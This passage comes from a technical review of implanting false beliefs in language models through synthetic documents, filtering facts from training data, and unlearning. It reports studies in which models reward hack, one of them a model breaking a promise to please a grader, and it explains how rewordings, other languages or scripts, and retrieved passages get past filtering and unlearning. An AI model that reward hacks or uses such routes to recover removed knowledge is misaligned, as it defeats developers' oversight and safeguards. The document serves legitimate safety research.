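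SDF beliefs also carried over to other languages. After training on English documents, the model gave the false answers about equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer between English and Arabic, but they pretrained smaller models from scratch on two languages. Llama 3.3 had already learned how to express the same ideas in many languages, which probably explains much of the difference.

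### Facts that come up too often or too rarely

Training a model on thousands of documents about one subject can make it mention that subject when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked the model for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy, it brought up Relyvrio.

They reduced this effect by mixing in ordinary web pages, which gave the model practice with other subjects. They also put the same tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the tag out of the training loss. The model then learns to write about the claim after the tag, but is less likely to bring it up elsewhere. Together, these measures greatly reduced unwanted mentions without weakening the belief much, although the model still mentioned the subject more often than the original did.

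Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had the opposite problem in 2026. Their models could answer direct questions about an implanted fact, but often didn't use it in tasks meant to show its effects. The researchers therefore dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. This makes the fact more likely to come up during a task, but also more likely to appear in unrelated answers, so developers have to choose based on what the fact is for.

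Matching the documents to the task also helped. A document about European regulators requiring error handling in TypeScript services is more likely to affect how a model rewrites a TypeScript program than a general document about regulators preferring defensive programming. Putting the test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, but it made some models much worse chat assistants. It also makes a successful test weaker evidence of general belief, because the model has already seen the test prompt next to the fact.

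*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar gap. SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the opinions models expressed when asked directly related questions. It did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations stating political opinions did affect a practical task, so SDF may be a poor choice for changing behaviour.

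These failures seem to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' success on practical tasks, but the prompts for those tasks sometimes contained strong hints. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Its test prompt asked for a better trading program and mentioned that traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The judge also skipped unclear answers, which may explain more of the difference.

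Implanted beliefs can still have large effects on behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The first copy's documents claimed that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the second copy's documents claimed the reverse. In a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise, the first copy broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the earlier version was less sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A small difference could also mean that the model used the implanted belief less often during the task.

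The Apollo researchers got good results with about 9,600 documents totalling 20.5 million tokens. Their documents were about four times as long as Slocum and colleagues', so the total amount of text was nearly the same. They also compared one pass over many documents with several passes over fewer, keeping the number of training tokens fixed. In several experiments, three passes over fewer documents worked best.

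A large corpus can also be repetitive. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times across Apollo's synthetic documents. The researchers reduced such repetition by listing names and phrases to avoid, and by adding randomly generated names to the writing prompts.

### Do related beliefs change too?

If a model accepts that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, it should also find it somewhat more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a test of this with three false claims and two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion weights. A probe estimated from the models' activations how likely each model considered a statement to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change after SDF:

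| False claim | Model size | The claim itself | Statements it makes more likely | Their negations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
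| Arithmetic depends on location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The claims always became more likely, but related statements shifted with them consistently only in the smaller model. That model's estimates for unrelated statements also changed, so some of its apparent reasoning may have been a general shift in its estimates. In the larger model, only the arithmetic claim clearly affected related statements.

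The dwarf planet results are hard to interpret because both models rated the claim as likely before training, at 0.94 and 0.85. Some of the related statements also follow only weakly from the claim. For example, schools could easily ignore a new dwarf planet. The experiment used only 20 related statements per claim, so it can't establish how far SDF beliefs usually spread. Slocum and colleagues' budget estimates suggest that these beliefs can spread further in a much larger model.

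Training on false documents may also weaken a model's general distinction between true and false statements. Before training, the probe's average estimate for the 8-billion-weight model was 0.88 higher for simple true statements than for simple false ones. After SDF, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, while training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left it at 0.88 and 0.89. The drop after SDF may therefore be at least partly due to unfamiliar text rather than false content.

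### Belief or role-play?

A model can pass many belief tests while only pretending to believe a claim, so passing them doesn't show that it believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* shows this with a false claim about honey spoiling. Given a system prompt to pretend the claim was true, the original model scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main tests, which used multiple-choice and open questions.

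Asking questions where pretending would harm someone may help distinguish pretence from belief. A model trained to avoid harm might drop the pretence, but would still give the dangerous answer if it believed the claim. An early test using the false claim that bleach is a good sports drink was inconclusive, perhaps because the fine-tuned model had not learned the claim well. In a more successful test by Slocum and colleagues, the pretending model gave false answers that could cause real harm much less often than the SDF model did, for subtle claims and for events before the training cutoff. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend.

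A stricter test is whether an implanted belief affects later training the same way a real one does. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers can prevent much of this misbehavior by adding a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable.

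Jose and Stastny tried to replace that prompt with a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it when challenged. But when they trained it on coding problems with exploitable tests, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

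The method worked better when it did not have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny also wrote documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that later learned to hack adopted those views. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that SDF works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. But whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so the method may not fail in the same way for a simple fact, such as who designed a bridge.

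### The objection that SDF damages trust

A model has less reason to trust what its developers teach it when SDF works better. Wang and colleagues warn that if models come to expect people to alter their beliefs, they may stop taking honest statements at face value. They also note that current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught falsehoods, although it's unclear whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight.

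Some safety researchers hope to make deals with AI systems, for example by offering a model something in return for revealing that it has harmful goals. Such a deal works only if the model can believe the offer. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* acknowledges that better methods for implanting beliefs make such offers harder to believe, but concludes that the benefits outweigh this drawback. One argument for this view is that honest developers would face the same problem, because a model can't rule out that someone has altered its beliefs about their honesty.

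Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research. They suggest that a developer who uses SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model that it has undergone SDF, without necessarily revealing which facts are false, and announce the decision publicly. They would be acting like a virology lecturer who warns students on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, included to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. The students could still trust the lecturer on other subjects.

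Critics reply that disclosure may make matters worse. Web text already exposes models to errors and lies, but fine-tuning is one of the few channels that developers fully control. Telling a model that this channel contains deliberate falsehoods gives it a reason to doubt everything it learned there. Limiting SDF to research models may not solve the problem either, because a deployed model can suspect it is in an experiment.

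Disclosing the use of SDF would probably not make it less effective in current models. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article before implanting false claims, and this did not weaken its belief in them. Documents that began with a notice that they were false still implanted all but the egregious claims. A developer can therefore be open about using SDF without making it much less effective, but the model may still be unable to work out which of its beliefs are false.

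## Removing a fact from the training data

A developer who implants a claim writes the documents that teach it. To keep a fact out of a model, a developer has to find documents that other people wrote, in whatever words they happened to use. Suppose a model shouldn't learn that Ilse Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge. The training corpus might contain these passages:

- "Ilse Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge."
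- "The Tarn Bridge opened in May. Its designer, Ilse Marrow, stayed at home."
- "Marrow's masterpiece still carries the road across the tarn."
- "One engineer designed every bridge on the coast road", on a page about the Tarn Bridge, and "Marrow designed the Fell Bridge, on the coast road", on another page.

A search for sentences that contain both full names finds only the first passage. A search for documents that contain both names also finds the second, but misses the third because it doesn't name the bridge. In the last case, neither page states the fact, though a reader of both could work it out. Such inferences are probably a minor source of knowledge, since Dai and colleagues found that models rarely manage to chain two facts from their training. Indirect wordings may matter more, because ordinary writing often uses pronouns and descriptions in place of names.

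### Ways to find the documents

An exact string search takes the least compute. To find a fact and not just a name, researchers usually search for co-occurrence, where the subject and object appear in the same sentence or document. This also catches pages that mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital of France.

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, so "Tarn" counts for more than "bridge". Embedding retrieval uses a model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. In principle it can match two texts that share no words. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each document a probability of belonging to an unwanted category. It works better for a broad category than for a single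 fact, which may have few examples.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows why a list of names is not enough to find the passages about an entity. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". The researchers annotated English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, a program that matches names to entities from their context, and a second that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. For 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, searching these annotations found more correct passages than string searches did. Adding aliases to the string search made it worse. When the researchers looked at large numbers of results, only 27% of the passages from one search with aliases were correct, compared with 84% for a search on the exact name and over 97% for the annotations.

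The pronouns and descriptions contributed little to this advantage, but the test was poorly suited to measuring them because the model that judged the passages often couldn't identify who "his" referred to without the earlier text. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens, only about 0.09% of the text used to train OLMo 2, took five days on eight powerful GPUs. The most useful source of annotations was Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which most web pages lack.

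Failing to remove an indirect mention of a fact may do less harm than failing to remove an explicit one. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts that came up very often in training, explicit names were somewhat more common for the ones their model got right. This is only a correlation, and they suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing pronouns with names.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, checked how many of the documents found by co-occurrence, BM25 and embeddings were relevant. GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and the set of questions. Many of the others were only about the same topic. The check can't measure how many relevant documents the searches missed, which matters more for removal.

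### Retraining on altered batches

The main experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues tests these methods by removing the documents they find and training again. It uses OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, whose developers published the training text in its original order. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find facts that the model first answers correctly at a particular checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continues to answer correctly later.
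2. Go back to an earlier checkpoint and search the text that the model saw between the two for documents that match those facts.
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones of almost exactly the same length.
4. Train on the altered text and ask about the facts again.

For simple facts, the researchers used ParaRel, with one template per relation and a list of possible answers. They removed documents that contained both the subject and the object of any of the 62 to 367 facts under study, replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stage of training. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer for each relation.

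They then replaced every document that contained either name. The model no longer learned the facts, but this required replacing 17.3% of the documents for the smallest group, which had 62 facts, and up to 43.7% for the others. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the model had not simply become worse at answering questions.

The facts may have survived the milder removal because the search missed documents that express a fact without using both names, or because the model linked the names through a chain of documents. The model may also have learned part of a fact from earlier batches, which the researchers left unchanged.

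The stricter removal succeeded even though it left the earlier batches in place, so those batches alone were not enough to produce correct answers. But they could have taught the model most of the link between Marrow and the bridge. The model might then have needed only a few more pages about either of them to start answering correctly, and the stricter removal would take those pages away. An undetected paraphrase such as "Marrow's masterpiece" would produce the same pattern of results, because it contains only one of the names. Removing the co-occurrences from the start of training would help to separate the two explanations.

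Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse, moving documents containing both names into an earlier batch. The model learned more of the facts early, but not all.

Many exam questions have no obvious subject and object to search for. For these, the researchers used BM25 and embeddings to find the 1,000 best-matching documents per question, with the correct answer included in the search. They again chose questions that the model had just learned to answer:

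| Questions | Model | Original text | BM25 matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

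Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%, so a lot of knowledge remained in every case. In early trials, doubling the number of documents per question made very little difference.

Word matching (BM25) worked better than embeddings, even though embeddings should be better at recognising paraphrases. Part of the reason may be that BM25 selected longer documents. For the larger model on MMLU, its matches made up 16.0% of the tokens, compared with 9.7% for the embedding matches, and it also removed more text in the other five comparisons. The extra text is probably not the only reason, because GPT-5 also rated BM25's documents as relevant more often. The groups of questions were small, with only 77 for the larger model on MMLU.

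### Removing facts from a whole corpus

Two experiments in 2026 filtered an entire corpus instead of one batch. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed 500 facts from the Persian text in different ways and tested each fact with five Persian templates. The model had to pick the right answer over four plausible wrong ones, such as other cities in the same country.

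| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without sentences containing the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences containing the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |
| Without random sentences containing no subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% |

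Persian training added about 21 points to the model's accuracy. Removing sentences with both names eliminated about a third of that gain, and removing every sentence with the subject eliminated about two thirds. A control that removed nearly as much text as the subject removal, but at random, left accuracy unchanged, so the loss came from removing information about the subjects.

Oji and colleagues suggest that the milder filter failed because the subject and object often appeared in neighbouring sentences. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the OLMo 2 results, because that filter removed whole documents. Some documents may also refer to the subject only by a pronoun or description, and neither filter would catch those.

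The neutral replacement sentences named the subject but gave no information about it. Accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points, or 22 facts, even though familiarity with the name might have been expected to help. The researchers suggest that the model learned an empty, Persian-only representation of the name, or that the repetitive sentences harmed the model. A developer might be able to use such sentences to suppress a fact further, but the difference is small and comes from a single experiment.

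Removing the facts from the Persian text did not stop the model from recalling them in English. It answered 51.6% of the English questions correctly after the subject removal, about the same as after training on the full Persian corpus. Some of this knowledge also carried over to Persian, where the model gave the right answer for 39.9% of the facts it could recall in English but only 24.4% of those it could not. Almost nothing carried over for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English corpus, but the model was right about half the time for those that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times. A developer who filters only one language may therefore leave facts about famous people accessible in another.

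In the second experiment, there are no earlier batches that a fact could have come from. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model from scratch on English Wikipedia and another on a filtered version. Their filter removed every sentence that contained both names in a fact the first model had learned, or known aliases of those names. It also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was too common. For example, sentences that mentioned only France stayed, because deleting them all would have distorted the corpus.

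The test covered 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings. Accuracy was 20.5% for the full model and 17.3% for the filtered one, but the losses and gains were each larger than this net drop. The filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model had learned and gained others, perhaps because the filter also removed competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for instance, a model may be more likely to pick Prague as the Czech capital.

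These figures imply that the full model had learned about 660 facts and that the filtered model still learned roughly 60% of them. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results even when they repeated the same training on the same text. Still, earlier batches can hardly explain the 400 or so facts the filtered model learned, because it was never trained on an unfiltered batch.

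Sindlinger and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. They looked for the source of the model's answers about facts that the filter had successfully removed. According to one version of the method, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact contained only one of its two names, while 19% contained both. Sentences with one name are far more common, so many may be on the list without helping the model learn the fact. But a sentence about Paris alone can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about France. If a model can guess a fact from associations like this, deleting every statement of the fact won't remove it from the model.

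### Reworded test questions

Developers face the same matching problem when they remove benchmark questions from training data so that a model can't learn the test in advance. They usually look for shared strings. GPT-3's developers searched for matching sequences of 13 words, and GPT-4's searched for matching sequences of 50 characters.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that reworded questions easily get past checks for test questions in training data. They had a language model rewrite test questions and, if a check still found a match, rewrite them again. Before training on the rewritten tests, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights scored 54.8% on MMLU and 28.7% on grade-school mathematics problems. Afterward, it scored 85.9% and 95.3% on the original tests. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU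 instead raised its score on the English original to 80.9%.

Wei and colleagues later inserted reworded MMLU questions into pretraining text and saw no such benefit. The difference may be because the models in the 2023 experiment trained on the rewritten questions 16 times, with no ordinary text mixed in.

Yang and colleagues then compared ways to detect the rewritten questions, using the F1 score:

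F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really match, and recall is the share of matching pairs that the method flags. The table gives the range of scores across three MMLU subjects:

| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten matching words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from one common model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
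| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search, then a language model's judgement | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The embedding methods flag any pair whose similarity is above a threshold, but no single threshold suits every subject. The last method avoids this problem by using embeddings only to find the closest candidates and having GPT-4 judge whether each pair matches. With this method, the researchers found reworded versions of 8% to 19% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in samples of three popular pretraining datasets.

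The problem persists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for items that teach a model to solve a particular test problem, even if the item and the problem look quite different. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. No standard method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Their definition of a match covers paraphrases and also more general problems that the same solution would solve, so string matching had little chance of catching many of the matches.

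They also fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose just as much, by about 20 points. Even if every version of a test problem were removed, a model could therefore still benefit from practising on similar ones. This matters less for a fact such as who designed a bridge. Practice with other bridges may help a model recall a name it has already seen, but it can't supply one that never appeared in the training text.

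### Filtering a hazardous topic

Filtering has worked much better against whole topics. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for hazardous biology. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents, and they trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled texts to distinguish hazardous from ordinary biology. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

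The researchers tested the models on questions about biology relevant to weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where a model scored each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall.

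The effect was also hard to reverse. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the strongest of the other methods.

However, the filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the filter would offer little protection if an attacker could connect the model to a search engine. Adding a method that disrupts how a trained model processes hazardous text stopped the models from using such passages, unless an attacker also fine-tuned the model.

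O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents that Claude had rewritten to contain false biology. This produced no clear improvement, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that rewriting each document separately did not create a coherent false belief. Synthetic document finetuning avoids this problem by basing every document on one shared description.

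An otherwise harmless document may also contain a hazardous passage. For example, GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its developers had selected English text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of general biology. They used a classifier to label each token, then either excluded medical tokens from the training loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

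They measured the effect by asking how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

Slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It is not yet known whether the methods keep becoming more effective in models hundreds of times larger.

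Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text and trained the model for long enough. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes another way to cope with labelling errors. During training, the method directs the unwanted knowledge into a dedicated part of the network, then sets that part to zero. When the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did when both removed the same amount of biology knowledge.

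In practice, filtering can be more basic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a text word for word, but it leaves differently worded statements of the same fact in place.

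### Why a single fact is harder to remove

A topic has its own vocabulary, so a document about growing dangerous viruses will usually contain several terms from a list of a few thousand, however its author phrases it. But the only distinctive words in the fact that Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge are the two names, and each of those also appears in many texts that don't mention the design.

If a developer removes only one fact, a model may still infer it from related facts. For example, a model trained on text that names the designer of every other bridge on the coast road may correctly name the Tarn Bridge's designer, even if that fact was never in its training data. A developer can prevent this by deleting everything about the bridge, since removing a whole topic also removes most of the clues to its details, but the model then won't be able to give the bridge's location or opening date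 either.

Removing a single fact also has a stricter standard for success than removing a topic. A filtered model passes a topic test if its average score over hundreds of questions is close to chance, even if it learned a few of the answers. That may be enough for hazardous biology, where an attacker needs many pieces of knowledge at once, but a single correct answer is a failure when the goal is to remove someone's home address.

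Deleting every mention of a subject is most practical for a private person, whose name may appear on only a few pages. The developer loses little text, and the model has few other facts from which to guess the deleted ones. A filter that searches for the name would still miss a page that identifies the person only by their job and street.

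## Unlearning a fact after training

To make a model unlearn a fact, a developer supplies a forget set, which contains the knowledge the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which contains the knowledge it should keep. The forget set states the fact in particular words, and the model may still recall the fact when a prompt words it differently.

### Gradient ascent, task vectors and preference optimisation

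Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a text. Gradient ascent goes the opposite way on the forget set. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, write each step as:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the average loss on the forget set, and η is the step size. Ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus.

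The loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so it has no upper limit. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer, which can damage the rest of the model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage to penalising every token in the forget set, including common words that the model needs everywhere (*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*). A variant called gradient difference limits the harm by training normally on the retain set at the same time.

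Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Its loss for one answer is:

Loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = P(answer now) / P(answer before unlearning)

At the start, r is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β set to 1, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO pushes about 2% as hard as gradient ascent.

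Task-vector subtraction starts by making the problem worse. The developer trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then moves the original weights away from that copy:

θ_unlearned = θ_original − α(θ_overfit − θ_original)

If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in the overfitted copy, it becomes 0.44 with α = 1 and 0.38 with α = 2. A larger α removes more of the fact, but also more of everything else the model has learned.

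### Forgetting and keeping as a trade-off

A forgetting score means little without a score for what the model kept, because a model that outputs nonsense has forgotten the forget set perfectly. Wu and colleagues save a series of models with increasing numbers of gradient ascent steps or increasing values of α. They score each model on the facts it should lose and the facts it should keep, divide each score by its starting value, and plot the second against the first.

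The area under this curve is called Norm-AUC. It is 0.5 if the model loses both groups of facts at the same rate, which means the unlearning isn't selective. If the model loses the target facts first, the curve rises above the diagonal and the area approaches 1.

Many of these tests use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove a few of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers can also train a comparison model that never saw those few. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use such a model to calculate how much access to a fact remains:

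Residual access = (P_unlearned − P_never trained) / (P_before − P_never trained)

If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 before unlearning and 0.3 afterwards, and a model that never saw the fact gives it with probability 0.1, then 25% of the first model's access to the fact remains, since (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores forgetting by the worst result across several paraphrases of a question, but scores retained knowledge by the average result. This makes sense because one leaked answer can defeat the purpose of unlearning, while a retained fact is still useful if the model fails to recall it under one odd wording.

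### Different questions about the same claim

In August 2026, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model that forgets a claim in one set of questions also forgets it in another. They extracted claims from scientific papers in the pretraining data of OLMo models and had GPT-5 write eight questions about each, in four formats. They kept the questions that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct could answer and divided them into two sets about the same claims. Then they unlearned one set with gradient difference. These are the model's error rates on 170 computer science claims:

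| Question format | Set used for unlearning | Other set about the same claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set. Most of the errors on the other set therefore probably existed before unlearning.

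The true-or-false result may exaggerate the problem. In the example that Paul and colleagues print, one question states the claim correctly and the other incorrectly, so the right answers are "true" and "false". If the two sets usually differed this way, a model could produce the pattern in the table just by learning to say "false". When the researchers unlearned the other set instead, the error rate was 49.5% on that set and 1.0% on the first, as one would expect if the model had learned to say "true". Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions are less open to this shortcut, and they still show a gap, though a smaller one.

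In some of the other experiments, forgetting did carry over to questions that weren't used for unlearning. When NPO combined with training on the retain set was used to remove medical claims from a Llama model, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the questions used for unlearning and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%. The same method gave similar results with claims from retracted papers.

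Claims from highly cited papers were usually harder to remove in both sets at once. Paul and colleagues suggest that many other texts repeat these claims, so the model has learned them in many forms. Citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a claim appears in the training data, and the comparison shows only a correlation.

### Reworded TOFU questions

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, published a more favourable result the same month. They removed two TOFU authors from a Llama model with 1 billion weights, then tested it on the original 40 questions and on a version of each that GPT had reworded. The rewordings had to keep the meaning but change the sentence structure, and to avoid copying more than three words in a row. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer after unlearning with two earlier methods, BLUR and PDU:

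| Unlearning method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| BLUR | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Before unlearning, the model did much worse on the reworded questions than on the original ones. Relative to that lower starting point, it kept 98% of its ability to answer the reworded questions after BLUR and 73% after PDU. On the original questions, it kept 44% after BLUR and 10% after PDU. A developer who tested only the original questions would think that PDU had removed nearly all of the targeted knowledge.

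However, six other methods still worked when the questions were reworded, with models answering only 0.5% to 2.5% of them correctly. These include SAUL, the researchers' own method, which stops training against the forget set once the loss there reaches a chosen level. The models still correctly answered 43% to 53% of reworded questions about other authors, compared with 57% before unlearning, so they had not lost their general ability to answer questions.

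BLUR and PDU had also caused less forgetting on the original questions, so their failure may come from stopping too early as well as from the kind of method. The test is also small, and each question changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

### Formats, scripts and languages

The format of an answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove knowledge about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King's birth year. One method, rejection tuning, trains the model to answer questions with "I don't know". It lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% for multiple-choice questions.

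Gradient ascent on plain text transferred better, but its effect also fell, from 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20% on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues point out that the model was never trained to suppress the letter "A". It had learned not to write "1947" after King's name, but it could still answer "A" when that option contained 1947.

One proposed method changes how the model represents the subject, so that it treats King as somebody else whatever the question. Like ROME, it makes a rank-one change to the weights. It removes everything the model knows about King, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants to delete only his birth year.

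Skow and colleagues tested many more variations, with 25 types of paraphrase and 174 combinations of language and script. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each unlearning run once the model had lost about 95% of its access to the facts in the language used for unlearning. When only the language of the question changed, the three methods still removed 91% to 96% of the access on average. When the answer also had to be in the new language, one method, RMU, removed just 63.5% and reached 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages.

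Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it largely intact in another script of the same language. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the probability of one answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script.

The English phrasing of a question also affected how much of the fact remained accessible after unlearning. For one invented author, the right answer still had a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me", compared with 0.621 for a reordered "What is" question. Across the three model families, the unlearned facts remained most accessible through paraphrases that changed a modal verb.

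A developer could make the model unlearn the fact in every language, but Skow and colleagues found that this did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. They instead selected a few languages from which the unlearning should carry over to the rest. This lowered residual access to the fact in the remaining languages by 8% to 27% compared with treating all source languages alike.

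### One description or three before unlearning

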